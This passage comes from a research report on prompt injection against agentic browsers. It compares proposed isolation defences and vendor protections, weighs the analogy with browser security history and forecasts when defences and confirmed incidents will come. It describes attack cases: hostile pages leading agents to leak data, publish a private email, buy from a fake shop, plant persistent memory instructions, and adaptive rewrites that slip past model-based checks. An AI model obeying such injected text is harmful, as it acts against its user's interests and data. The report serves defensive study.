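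A user who asks for "a coffee maker" hasn't said which shops the agent may visit, so ceLLMate has a language model decide. When the request named the sites, three leading models found the right ones in at least 93% of cases and exactly the right policies in more than 94%. They were less reliable with details such as spending limits, getting everything right in 81 to 97% of 32 shopping tasks.

In most of the errors that Meng and colleagues describe, the model left out a site or a permission, which would annoy the user rather than help an attacker. Others granted too much access. For example, when asked to post a question on the product page of a Sony television, with no shop named, models often permitted Sony's website. ceLLMate is meant to reject such vague requests, which protects the user but also rules out many of the requests people make to their agents.

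A list of sites is still much safer if the model writes it from the user's words alone than if the model can add to it after reading a web page, because an injection in the page could cause the model to add the attacker's site. SOPGuard has a milder form of this problem, since its model has already read the hostile page when it decides where a piece of text came from.

### Users who approve everything

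SOPGuard, INTACT and SPIDES all leave the decision to the user when the software can't make it. The SPIDES tests assumed that the user knew which requests were safe. Real users will sometimes be tired or in a hurry, and because most requests they see will be harmless, they will get into the habit of approving them.

The designs differ in how much protection they would lose if the user approved every request. SOPGuard would stop nothing, and SPIDES would lose both of its guarantees for the actions it asked the user to approve. With INTACT, the 12.8% of attacks that reached users as requests would succeed, still far fewer than the 73.1% that got through an ordinary planner. UCM would keep its protection except where it asks the user to release free text. ceLLMate asks for approval only once, at the start, before any attacker has had a chance to influence the request.

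Users should pay more attention to each approval request when there are fewer of them. SPIDES asked for approval 1.84 times per completed task on average, so a user who gave it ten tasks a day would see about eighteen requests. SOPGuard asked only 0.22 times per task, but it let through many more attacks than SPIDES. It also made unnecessary requests. One task was to compare a discount on a deals website with the regular price on a shopping search engine, which requires taking the product's name from one site to the other. SOPGuard asked for approval in all 25 runs, and SPIDES in four.

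### Harm within a permitted site

SOPGuard did not intervene when a hostile message instructed the agent to put the user's private email address in a public profile. SPIDES let the agent type the address because the receiving origin was allowed to read it. It then blocked the click that would have saved the profile, because the message had made the context untrusted.

This worked because publishing required a separate click. SPIDES lists origins as readers, not individual people, so it treats a private message to a friend the same as one to a stranger on the same network. Its developers acknowledge that this could let some attacks within a site through. ceLLMate could in principle forbid changes to a profile while allowing messages, but only if someone foresees the problem and writes the policy.

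### What vendors have shipped

Among leading browsers, Chrome comes closest to these designs with Agent Origin Sets, which Google described in December 2025. They limit Chrome's agent to sites relevant to the task, some of which it can only read and others it can both read and act on. Chrome keeps frames from unrelated origins out of the model's input. A second model, which receives no web content, reviews each action. Google built these limits into the agent, so users don't have to turn them on.

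Agent Origin Sets leave two clear gaps. Iqbal points out that they don't hide text that a third party's script writes into the main page. Meng and colleagues object that permission to read or to act is too coarse, because an agent allowed to act on a shop's site can do anything the site permits. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found in early 2026 that Chrome with Gemini could read frames from other origins. They may have tested a part of the product that the new limits did not cover, or the agent may have judged the frames relevant to the question.

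Other vendors mostly restrict the agent's actions rather than where data can go. Anthropic blocked Claude for Chrome from some categories of website, including financial services, when it began testing the extension in August 2025. The extension also requests approval by default. OpenAI launched Atlas in October 2025 with an option to run the agent without the user's logins. This option removes the ambient authority that most of the thefts depend on, but the user has to turn it on. Firefox's assistant had very little access to pages in early 2026.

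The default protections either remove abilities, as in Firefox, or depend on the user or a fairly coarse list of sites. None of these products is known to track labels through the agent's work as SPIDES does.

### Page tools and standards

A shared standard would give website owners one format to support. At present UCM, SPIDES and ceLLMate each have their own, and an owner who adopted one would get no protection under the other two. The UCM and ceLLMate papers both express hope for a standard.

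The most relevant work is WebMCP, a draft specification at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). It would let a page offer an agent named tools, such as one for checking out, so the agent would no longer have to guess what a button does. That could close one of the two gaps that make browsers hard to secure. But the draft gives the same access to the tools to every script on the page, usually including some from advertisers and other outside companies. One of these scripts could replace a shop's checkout tool with its own.

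In *WebMCP-Phalanx*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) reproduced such attacks on the June 2026 draft and built a two-layer defence. In the first layer, the browser gives each script an unforgeable token for the tools it registers, much like Hardy's capabilities, and only the token's holder can change or remove those tools. Attempts to replace or remove another script's tools succeeded in all 20 runs without the tokens and in none with them. However, the tokens don't show whether the site trusts a script, because an advertiser's script also gets tokens for its own tools.

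In the second layer, a quarantined model checks the tools' descriptions and results for injections before the main model reads them. It stopped all 80 injections in descriptions, 69 of which had succeeded without a defence, and cut successful injections in results from 42 of 80 to two. The agent completed 56 of 80 tasks during the attacks on descriptions, compared with 61 without an attack, a difference that could easily be chance. But an attacker who knew the quarantined model's instructions and saw the outcome of each attempt got 15 of 16 attacks past the check on descriptions, usually after a single rewrite. The tokens aren't vulnerable to such rewriting because they don't depend on interpreting text.

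Lee, Chang and colleagues ask the W3C to make two additions to the draft while it is still easy to change. The browser should record which script registered each tool, because page scripts can fake their own identity and so can't reliably provide this information. A website should also be able to declare which scripts it trusts.

Other standards bodies have offered less so far. The IETF's revised cookie standard doesn't help an agent tell whose text it is reading. In January 2026, NIST, the US standards institute, asked the public for information on securing AI agents, a very early step in writing guidance.

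## Where the comparison with browsers holds and where it fails

The browser record can help to estimate how long agents will take to become safe only if the two cases are alike in the ways that matter. The argument from analogy has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Browsers and agents both mix content from parties that don't trust each other.
2. Both act with their user's authority.
3. Both reached the public before anyone had settled where their boundaries should be.
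4. So agents' isolation will probably improve along a similar course, and perhaps over a similar time.

Trail of Bits comes close to this argument when it writes that browsers with built-in agents are "essentially starting the security journey over again". It wants to extend the same-origin policy to agents, partly because developers already understand that policy. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) also treats prompt injection as a later form of older flaws such as cross-site scripting. The weakest step in the argument is inferring a similar repair time from a similar problem, because two problems can have the same cause and very different fixes.

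### How well the premises hold

Like browsers, agents mix content from parties that don't trust each other, but agents mix it more thoroughly. For example, the text of a heading may lead an agent to submit a form, which heading text can't do in a browser.

Iqbal lists three web protections that agents undo. The first is the separation of origins. The second is the cleaning of untrusted input, which removes code but not instructions in plain English. The third is the human user, whom browsers rely on when they require a real click before a page opens a pop-up or show the site's address at the top of the window.

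Browsers also had better information about the source of the code they ran. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, among others, points out that a website's owner decides which scripts to include and that most scripts come from an explicit address. No one selects an agent's instructions in the same way. Its user gives it a loosely worded task, and it picks up further instructions from documentation, add-ons and web pages, often with no reliable sign of who wrote them.

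The premise about authority holds too, though an agent can do more with a user's login than a forged request can, including completing a whole purchase. Iqbal describes a test in which researchers asked Comet to buy an Apple Watch from a fake Walmart shop. In some runs, Comet filled in the saved address and card details and completed the order within seconds, without asking for confirmation.

Agentic browsers, like early web browsers, were released before vendors had agreed on security rules. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found so many differences among seven agentic browsers that they called the agents' relation to existing browser security "not settled or standardized". In 1996, similarly, Netscape had a same-origin policy with gaps and Microsoft had none. But Netscape released JavaScript four years before anyone at Microsoft or CERT had a name for cross-site scripting. Greshake and colleagues,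 by contrast, had publicly described indirect prompt injection more than two and a half years before OpenAI launched Atlas in October 2025. Today's vendors therefore have the advantage of knowing about the problem, but they still released their products.

The premises are broadly true, but they don't explain why browser repairs took so long. Repairs were slow mainly because strong protections broke legitimate websites and website owners had to do much of the work. Agent security will follow a similar course only if it meets similar obstacles.

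### A model has no grammar to enforce

A website can display a stranger's comment safely because code on a web page follows a fixed grammar. In a process called escaping, the website replaces the character that opens a piece of code with a harmless substitute, and the browser then shows the character instead of acting on it. English has no character that marks the start of an instruction, so text given to a language model can't be escaped this way. This is the strongest objection to the analogy, since it means the kind of repair that worked on the web may not exist for language models.

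David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), set out the objection in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A database treats commands and data differently, but a language model just predicts the next token. It has no built-in distinction between the two, so developers can only add one through training. David C therefore thinks that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" the way SQL injection can be. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, such as Hardy's compiler, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable". He suggests that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

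SQL injection took more than a decade to recede, even though it has a clean technical fix. According to David C's history of the flaw, researchers described the attack in the 1990s, it peaked in about 2010, and a decade of breaches led to better defaults. He says it is now rare on websites, which may overstate the decline a little, as MITRE ranked it second among software weaknesses in 2025.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) give the objection a mathematical form in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*. Suppose half of the pieces of text in a model are trusted and half are not, and someone tries to tell them apart from the model's internal representation of each piece. The best possible method will still be wrong with probability

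½ × (1 − *TV*)

where *TV* is the total variation distance between the representations of trusted and untrusted text. It ranges from 0, if the two kinds have identical distributions, to 1, if they never overlap. At a distance of 0.98, the best method would be wrong 1% of the time. Only a distance of exactly 1 allows perfect separation.

Some overlap is certain for single words, because a word such as "the" starts with the same representation whoever wrote it. For the model's later layers, which take the context into account, Pant and colleagues assume an overlap rather than prove it. They also give no minimum error rate, so it could be one in three or one in a billion. Their result is a good reason not to expect a guarantee from the model alone, but it doesn't show that attacks will stay common. They exclude systems in which separate software decides what the agent may do.

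OpenAI largely agrees, despite its commercial interest in a more hopeful view. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), it wrote that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It expects to work on the problem for years and to make attacks steadily harder and more expensive. The Decoder, in *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*, took this as casting doubt on the whole idea of AI agents.

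Agents lack a formal grammar that separates instructions from data. This distinguishes their failures from most classes of browser isolation failure, but less clearly from cross-site scripting. Escaping works, but cross-site scripting still has no default defence because the browser can't distinguish the scripts the website's owner wanted from those an attacker injected. A model has a similar problem identifying which instructions it was meant to follow. If cross-site scripting is the closest precedent, the browser record can't show how long it takes to make the software that reads the input immune, because that work is unfinished in browsers too.

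### Limiting the damage instead

A system can be reasonably safe even if its model can be deceived, as long as the deceived model can't do much harm. David C recommends restricting the system's actions with ordinary software, and quotes a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: a model that processes text from some party should have only that party's privileges. Under this rule, a model reading a stranger's email could use only the tools that the stranger could use.

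*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs. Chrome's site isolation makes the same assumption about renderers, so the comparison with browsers is strongest here. Software limits also have an advantage over training, because when a vendor narrows the list of permitted actions, every action that was already blocked stays blocked, provided the enforcement works. A retrained model may become worse at resisting an attack it used to resist.

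OpenAI makes its best case for this approach in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026). Companies limit the refunds that any customer-service employee can give because callers lie to them, and OpenAI applies the same thinking to ChatGPT. Its Safe Url feature tries to detect when the assistant is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, then asks the user to approve the transfer or blocks it. OpenAI needed a safeguard like this because model training had not been enough. In 2025, outside researchers reported an attack that used an email written to look like routine office business, and it worked in half of the tests with a particular user request.

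The comparison with employees is weak in one respect, however, because a con artist has to deceive each employee separately, while an injection that works on one copy of a model will probably work on many others. A limit that keeps the loss from one deceived employee tolerable may therefore be too loose for an agent with millions of users.

Some evidence suggests that software limits hold up when attackers adapt. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, tested Progent, a program that checks each of an agent's tool calls against a set of permissions. With a small open model, Progent cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. They then wrote an attack that tried to get the harmful action past Progent by presenting it as harmless and already authorised. It succeeded only 2.6% of the time.

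The test was mild. It used only one kind of adapted attack, and Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the attack's gentler wording also made the agent less likely to obey it. The protection also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the agent needed about fifteen times as many model calls. Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools of this type, so they deserve credit for reporting these drawbacks openly.

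Software limits help much less when a stranger's text is supposed to affect what the agent does. For example, a user may ask an agent to read an email and, if it is a meeting request, add the meeting to the calendar. Narisetty and colleagues consider such tasks the deepest open problem because nobody has a principled account of which ones can be made secure.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, turn this into a general argument. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. Separating instructions from data doesn't help an agent decide whether that claim is true. An agent that ignores all such claims will reject genuine approvals, and one that accepts them all will pay fraudsters. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian conclude that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without also blocking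 some legitimate requests.

Their experiments support the view that false context is hard to detect. They wrote 4,200 pairs of emails that differed in one clause, where one version claimed authority for the request. Two injection detectors scored between 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. In another test, fewer than 1% of fixed attacks succeeded against an email assistant, but 96.7% succeeded when the attacker could keep adjusting the false context.

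By this argument, isolation is limited but still useful. The same-origin policy doesn't stop a fake bank page from asking for a password either, and few people would call that a failure of the policy. An agent can sometimes check a claim elsewhere, for example by looking for the approval in the company's own records, but many claims have no such record. Even when isolation prevents a travel blog from emptying a bank account, a plausible lie can still affect a decision that the user has left to the agent. The browser record is therefore a sensible guide to when agents will have good isolation, but a poor guide to when they will stop being deceived.

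### Tasks that need several sites

A web page can usually do its job without reading other websites, but an agent is often useful because it combines information from several of them. Roesner and Kohlbrenner acknowledge that an agent may therefore need to see across origins. If it does, strict separation would restrict agents much more than it restricted web pages.

Nobody has published a good count of how often real users ask for tasks that involve more than one site. The nearest figure comes from *WebAnything* (2026), a collection of training environments for agents, where 2,326 of 6,172 tasks (37.7%) did. Software assigned those labels, and the tasks aren't a sample of users' requests, so the true share could be quite different. In another set of tasks, *CAP* (2026), every website is essential, and the agent has to discover during the task whatever it carries from one site to the next.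 An agent could hardly complete any of these under Trail of Bits' simple rule, which allows contact with only one origin once a page has entered the conversation.

The web faced a milder version of this problem and dealt with it by making exceptions to the same-origin policy, such as embedded images and scripts, postMessage, and cross-origin resource sharing. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives two further examples, Content Security Policy and sandboxed frames, which admit outside content with limited powers. These exceptions kept the policy usable, but developers often made them too permissive, as many did with postMessage.

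Agents will need exceptions too, and theirs are harder to write. A shop's owner knows in advance which payment company the shop uses, but an agent may discover only halfway through a task that it needs another site, and a hostile page can falsely indicate that it needs one. Research on information-flow control has long allowed exceptions that release a particular secret or treat a particular piece of untrusted data as trusted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes deciding safely when to grant them as a longstanding challenge.

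Separation may nevertheless reduce an agent's usefulness less than this suggests. Wang and colleagues found no measurable loss of usefulness from SOPGuard on three general benchmarks or on 100 harmless tasks that involved different origins. SOPGuard asks the user about a transfer between sites instead of forbidding it, which takes some of the user's attention, and the benchmarks don't measure that. The objection is therefore a good one against strict separation but much weaker against separation with exceptions.

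*Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) recommends avoiding the problem by replacing agents that can browse anywhere with specialised tools whose limits are written in code. After a year of running a browser agent at his company, FillApp, Vardanyan considers general-purpose autonomous browsing fundamentally unsafe. Even a 1% failure rate seems too high to him when an agent has access to banking, email and company systems. FillApp sells an agent, so he may favour the design he knows how to sell, but removing a feature that nobody could secure worked for browser plug-ins after browsers could do most of the same things themselves. Specialised tools don't yet replace an agent that can visit any site.

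### What could change the pace

Agents differ from browsers in several ways that could shorten or lengthen the hardening lag. The sources show that most of these differences exist, but their effect on the lag is a matter of judgement.

| Factor | Likely effect on the lag | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Few vendors | Shorter | Judgement from the browser record |
| Automatic updates | Shorter | Documented for Atlas, effect is judgement |
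| Known design lessons | Shorter | Documented in prototypes, effect is judgement |
| AI that finds and fixes flaws | Shorter for software bugs, unclear for injections | One vendor's account, effect is judgement |
| Growing autonomy | Longer | Judgement |
| Persistent memory | Longer | Documented attack, effect is judgement |
| Many tool makers | Longer | Documented in a draft standard, effect is judgement |
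| Commercial pressure | Longer | Mostly judgement |
| Late browser patches | Little | Documented delays, effect is judgement |

A small number of companies make the leading agentic browsers, and they can change the agent's software without waiting for website owners. This is probably the most important advantage, because the slowest browser defences were those that each website had to adopt. Vendors can also deliver changes quickly. By December 2025, OpenAI had given all Atlas users a model trained against newly discovered attacks. But quick updates don't necessarily provide lasting protection. Months later, Atlas still leaked data in most of Wang and colleagues' runs that included an injection.

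Prototype defences have also appeared sooner for agents than they did for browsers. Experimental browsers that put each origin in its own process appeared about twelve years after Netscape introduced the same-origin policy. CaMeL and FIDES appeared only about two years after Greshake and colleagues' paper, because their designers could reuse ideas from the 1970s. But Chrome's users didn't get site isolation until a decade after the experimental browsers, so a good prototype doesn't mean that a default defence is close.

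AI can help vendors find flaws before attackers do. OpenAI trained a model to attack Atlas. The model tries an injection on a simulated copy of the agent, reads the agent's reasoning and revises the attack. One attack made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead of writing an out-of-office reply. OpenAI reports that the model found strategies that human testers and outside researchers had missed. The model has an advantage over criminals, who can't see the agent's full reasoning. But criminals can also use AI, and they need only one attack that works. AI will probably help defenders most with ordinary bugs, such as a missing check on who sent a message, because a correct fix for such a bug lasts.

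Growing autonomy delays defences. An agent that runs for hours gives its user fewer chances to notice a mistake, and it needs broader permissions from the start. OpenAI's automated attacker could steer agents through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps. No source measures the length of the delay, but each new ability gives vendors another boundary to protect.

An agent's memory lets an attack outlast the session in which it began. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on ChatGPT's Mac app in which a document or website planted instructions in the app's memories, causing it to send the user's later conversations to the attacker. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (2026) observes that the main benchmarks mostly test injections within a single session, so a vendor could score well and still miss attacks like this. Stored cross-site scripting also persists, but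 only on one website, whereas an agent can carry a planted instruction to every site it visits.

The advantage of having few vendors will shrink if many other companies supply the agent's tools. Lee and colleagues found that the origin model doesn't fully cover the risks of tools that web pages offer under the WebMCP draft. Website owners and add-on makers would have to do part of the security work, as they did with Content Security Policy.

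Commercial pressure is harder to document. *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach* (Horne, 2026) reported that all six tools in LayerX's June 2026 test leaked data and that most of the vendors had not yet fixed the problem. They may have put new features first, or the problem may be hard to fix. Still, a vendor whose agent refuses more tasks or asks more questions may lose users to a less careful competitor, as Firefox risked with its cookie default.

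The delays in browser patches that Trail of Bits found expose users to attacks that Chrome already stops, but a few months add little to a lag that may last for years.

Most of the factors that favour a short repair time apply to flaws in the vendors' own software, such as unchecked messages and agents that can read every frame. Autonomy, memory and outside tools mainly make it harder to contain hostile text that the agent is supposed to read. Repair times for agents will therefore probably vary by type of flaw, as they did for browsers, and flaws in the vendors' software should get lasting default defences first.

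## Forecast of how long agent isolation will take and which incidents will come first

Most people estimate how long a task will take by imagining its steps and adding up the times. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued in 1979 that this "inside view" makes people too optimistic. LessWrong's *Outside View* gives the example of Japanese students who expected to finish their essays an average of ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. Taking the "outside view" means looking at how long similar tasks took in the past. Reference-class forecasting is a procedure for doing this. The forecaster chooses a set of past cases, lists their outcomes and uses the spread as the starting estimate for the new case.

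### How accurate reference classes and analogies are

*Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues) reviewed 61 papers on the method, many about the cost of large building projects. For a railway, past overruns imply that planners should add 40% to their first estimate to have a 50% chance of staying within the new budget, and 68% to have a 90% chance.

The results are mixed but mostly favourable. The method improved cost forecasts for 420 public buildings in Turkey. It offered little to Iceland's road planners, whose forecasts were already good. A long study of one Danish public project found no improvement. In a comparison on one construction project, the method beat two others only when the past projects closely resembled the new one. An earlier review that Cantarelli and colleagues cite found no statistically validated tests of the method outside engineering.

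The browser record is a weak reference class by these standards, because it has six cases and they only partly resemble agents. A broader class would have more cases, but they would resemble agents less. People who estimate the cost of fusion power plants have a similar problem. Nobody has built one, so they use other new and complex projects instead. Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023) quotes Kahneman's advice to try more than one reference class and think harder if they disagree.

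Forecasting from analogies has a modest record too. In *Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007), experts predicted decisions in eight conflicts. Those who used no special method were right 32% of the time, little better than chance. Accuracy rose to 46% when experts listed similar past cases and rated their similarity, and an administrator derived the forecasts from their answers. It reached 60% among experts who knew at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. These forecasts were about people's decisions, which may be easier or harder to predict than dates.

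### What others have predicted

Public forecasts about agent security mostly concern incidents, and few are precise enough to score. For the *ICLR 2025 Prompt Injection Poll*, Jagielski (2025) asked more than twenty researchers for the worst outcome of prompt injection they expected that year. About a dozen named malicious code written by a coding agent, and about as many named stolen data. Others expected little harm. Javier Rando thought criminals would have easier, more profitable attacks, and Yiming Zhang guessed damages would stay below $10 million.

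The sceptics seem to have been closer to right, because the known cases made public in 2025 were two demonstrations and a scam advertisement with no confirmed victim. But nobody has added up the losses, so Zhang's figure can't be checked.

Manifold's play-money prediction market *Computer-use AI agent gets scammed / falls victim to a phishing attack* at one point showed an 86% chance that this would happen in 2025. One participant reasonably asked how far the scam had to go to count. Researchers have had Comet buy from a fake Walmart shop, but this was their own test, and no ordinary user lost money.

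In *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, Willison (2026) forecast on 8 January that coding agents would have a "Challenger disaster" within a year. The name refers to the space shuttle lost in 1986 after people had grown used to a known danger. The worst version would be a worm that used prompt injection to infect programmers' computers and add itself to the software packages they publish. Willison admitted to predicting a headline-grabbing attack every six months, and "every six months it doesn't happen". With a month of the forecast period left, none of the fourteen cases described earlier comes close to such a disaster.

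The other forecast, that the industry would solve sandboxing, looks too optimistic. Sandboxing means running other people's code where it can't damage the computer, and in November 2026 a browser extension could still use Claude Desktop to install a package that ran code on the user's machine.

Gartner, a research and advisory company, has published the most numerical forecasts. Intelligent CXO's *By 2028, a quarter of enterprise breaches will be traced back to* (2024) reports Gartner's prediction that abuse of AI agents will account for 25% of companies' security breaches by 2028. In April 2026, Gartner (2026) predicted that 15% of companies' generative AI applications would have at least one major security incident a year by 2029, up from 3% in 2025, which implies that the share will grow by about 50% a year. A month earlier, Gartner had predicted that incidents involving custom-built AI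 applications would account for half of companies' incident-response work by 2028.

None of these forecasts has reached its target date. They also cover many AI applications that never browse the web, and the announcements don't define a major incident. Gartner has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells advice on technology risks, and its April announcement ends by promoting its research and conferences. The numbers could still be right, but they deserve little weight without a published method.

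In late 2025, Gartner advised companies to block AI browsers for the foreseeable future. According to Thurrott's *Gartner*, it expected even understanding the risks to take "years, not months" and thought eliminating them was unlikely. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* adds the complaint that default settings put user experience ahead of security. Several browser defences stayed optional for so long for the same reason.

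Google expects injection attempts to become more frequent and more sophisticated in the near future, because agents are becoming more valuable targets and automation makes attacks cheaper. It gives no number or date for this forecast.

### Adding the browser lags to three start dates

Across the six browser classes, the shortest hardening lag was 0.5 years, the median was about 22.5 years, and the longest was 29.8 years so far. The table adds these lags to three possible start dates for agents.

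| Start of the clock | Shortest lag | Median lag | Longest lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming of prompt injection, September 2022 | March 2023 | March 2045 | Mid-2052 |
| First systematic paper, February 2023 | August 2023 | August 2045 | Late 2052 |
| Release of ChatGPT Atlas, October 2025 | April 2026 | April 2048 | Mid-2055 |

February 2023, when Greshake and colleagues published their paper, fits the definition best, because the September 2022 examples did not involve text from web pages. One could also argue for October 2025, when Atlas was released, because vendors could hardly secure agentic browsers by default before releasing them. Comet was in use a few months earlier, but that difference is small compared with a lag of decades.

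All the dates in the shortest-lag column have passed without a lasting default defence. Agent isolation is therefore not following the same course as Spectre, for which Chrome had a defence almost ready when the problem became public. If Spectre is excluded, the median browser lag is about 25 years, which would put the estimate counted from February 2023 at early 2048.

### Adjusting for speed

Agent vendors have some advantages over the early browser makers, mainly that there are few of them, they can update their products quickly and they can reuse old designs. Growing autonomy, persistent memory and outside tool makers work against them. Two comparisons give a rough idea of the net effect so far:

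- **Prototypes:** CaMeL and FIDES took about two years to appear, compared with about twelve for the experimental browsers, so agents were six times as fast.
- **First default protection of any kind:** Browsers took nine to ten years at the median, counting protections that later failed. Chrome's limits on its agent's origins came less than three years after the 2023 paper, or about three and a half times as fast.

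Neither comparison covers the slowest part of the browser record, the wait between a first protection and one that lasts. Nobody knows yet whether agents will get through that part faster. This report's central estimate is that the whole process will be 2.5 times as fast for agents as it was for browsers, which is about the geometric mean of no speedup and the sixfold speedup in prototypes. This estimate is a judgement and could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

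| Start of the clock | Median lag divided by 2.5 (9 years) | Longest lag divided by 2.5 (11.9 years) |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | September 2031 | Mid-2034 |
| February 2023 | February 2032 | Early 2035 |
| October 2025 | October 2034 | Late 2037 |

Following Kahneman's advice, we can check the estimate by counting from the first defence instead of the first description. In browsers, the wait from first defence to lasting default was 0.5 years for Spectre, about 4 for request forgery, 11.6 for clickjacking, about 15 for visited links and over 29 for DNS rebinding. For cross-site scripting it is almost 18 years so far. The median is about 13 years. Adding this to December 2025, when Google described Chrome's limits, gives early 2039, or 2031 after the same adjustment for speed. The two results agree well, but both use the same six classes, so the agreement is less reassuring than it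 looks.

Vendors can be slow to fix a flaw even when they control the whole repair. Browser makers needed no help from website owners to stop either Spectre or the leak of browsing history through visited links, yet they took six months to stop Spectre and about 25 years to stop the leak. Urgency probably explains much of the difference, and the urgency of isolating agents will depend on how much harm people can see.

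### What vendors have already shipped

Any estimate of the remaining time must include the defences already in use. Chrome has the most complete set, built around Agent Origin Sets, which separate the sites an agent may only read from those where it may also act. Ordinary software also restricts web addresses written by the model to known public ones, so that an address can't carry private data out (Parker, 2025, *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*). Chrome asks the user before the agent opens certain sensitive sites, such as banks, or signs in with a saved password, and it tries to ask before purchases and messages.

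However, Parker says that Google first shipped a simpler version with only the list of sites that the agent may both read and act on. An agent with only that list can copy private data from any permitted site to any other. The simpler version might also help explain why Roesner and Kohlbrenner found, a few weeks later, that Chrome's agent was reading frames from other origins. Google Cloud has since described the origin limits, and the second model that reviews each action, as protections for Chrome's "auto browse" feature.

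OpenAI has taken a different approach for users who face unusual risks. Its Lockdown Mode turns off live browsing, agent mode and deep research, according to *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* (Constantin, 2026). This is a first defence, but it works by removing the agent, so it can't become the default for a product that people buy for its agent.

The vendors are also moving at different speeds. PointGuard AI's *BioShocking Tricks AI Browsers Into Handing Over User Passwords* describes their responses to LayerX's June 2026 attack. OpenAI fixed the flaw in Atlas, while Anthropic tried to do the same for its extension but reportedly failed. Perplexity decided against a fix, and the three smaller companies did not reply to LayerX. PointGuard AI sells security products, but if its account is right, isolation could become the default across the leading products years after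 it does in the best of them.

### Probabilities for three milestones

The estimates below are this report's own. They use the following definitions, so that other people can check them:

- **Default defence:** Software outside the model keeps content from one origin from making the agent read or act on an unrelated one. It is on for all users of Chrome and at least two of Atlas, Comet, Edge and Claude for Chrome, and nobody publishes a general way around it for a year.
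- **Published standard:** The W3C or IETF publishes a finished specification for keeping different parties' content apart when an agent reads it. Drafts don't count.
- **Measured decline:** At least three yearly measurements of agents in real use, made in the same way, show that the rate of successful attacks has fallen by half or more.

| Milestone | Median | 80% range | By end of 2028 | By end of 2030 | By end of 2035 | By end of 2040 |
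|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default defence | 2032 | 2028 to 2045 | 15% | 35% | 70% | 85% |
| Published standard | 2032 | 2028 to 2040 | 10% | 35% | 75% | 90% |
| Measured decline | 2038 | 2030 to after 2050 | 3% | 10% | 35% | 60% |

The median for a default defence is the result of the calculation that starts in February 2023. The range is wider than the six browser lags alone would give because the adjustment for speed is so uncertain. A default defence would not stop attacks within one site, or false claims that mislead an agent without crossing a boundary.

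The closest precedent for the standard is the same-origin policy, which reached users in 1996 and became a written standard in December 2011. If the agent standard took as long after the release of Atlas, it would arrive in mid-2041, or in early 2032 at 2.5 times the speed. The WebMCP draft gives the W3C a head start, but it covers only the tools that pages offer to agents, not everything that agents read. Even a finished standard could change little, since vendors may ignore it or website owners may never add the labels it requires.

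The measured decline is likely to come last because nobody yet publishes the necessary measurements. Google reported a 32% rise in malicious injections, but that figure covers attempts, most of which probably fail, so it can't serve as a baseline for successful attacks. Parker says that Google continually measures how often automated attacks succeed against Chrome's agent. Publishing that rate every year would help, although it comes from Google's tests rather than attacks on real users.

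Past experience gives little reason to expect a quick decline in prompt injection through web pages. SQL injection, which isn't a browser flaw, peaked about a decade or more after researchers first described it. If prompt injection follows the same course, it will peak in about 2033 or later. There is perhaps a one in four chance that no decline meets the definition by 2050, either because attacks remain common or because nobody measures them consistently.

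### Which incidents will come first

Researchers have already demonstrated most of the attacks that people worry about, so it is more useful to forecast when each type will first cause confirmed harm. Harm counts as confirmed when a vendor, a court or an identified victim confirms that real users lost data, money or control of an account. The types are listed in the expected order of first confirmed harm, and the probabilities are again this report's own estimates.

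| Type of incident | Browser precedent | Present evidence | Confirmed harm by end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading data across sites | Gaps in the same-origin policy, from 1996 | Leaks from Atlas and Comet in tests | 80% |
| Forged actions on logged-in accounts | Request forgery, described in 2000 | Live web pages that seek payments | 65% |
| Stored injections that spread between users | The Samy worm, 2005 | Planted memories and injections on an agent network | 35% |
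| Over-privileged extensions and tools | Plug-ins and extensions with broad access | Demonstrations on five products | 30% |
| Policy exceptions and side channels | The cookie exception, and Spectre | A gap in Lockdown Mode | 10% |

Theft of data across sites comes first because it needs the fewest permissions. The agent only has to read one page and send text to another, and in tests by Wang and colleagues it often did both without asking. Vendors ask for confirmation mostly before payments and messages, which leaves data less protected. The main reason to doubt this forecast is that victims may never notice a theft, so one could happen long before anyone confirms it.

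Forged actions have a clearer motive and leave evidence, such as a payment on a bank statement. Criminals have already published pages containing instructions for agents to buy things. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* quotes researchers at the security company Forcepoint, who found the same injection templates on several domains, which they took as a sign that attackers use organised tools. Confirmation requests should stop many of these attempts. Banks can also reverse some payments, which reduces the loss but not the number of incidents.

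To spread, an injection would have to make one user's agent publish text that other users' agents then read. Cross-site scripting reached this stage with the Samy worm, five years and eight months after CERT's advisory. The same interval after February 2023 ends in October 2028. Some of the necessary conditions already exist. The University of Washington's Security and Privacy Research Lab summarises a study in which instructions planted in agents' memory files affected both the current session and later ones.

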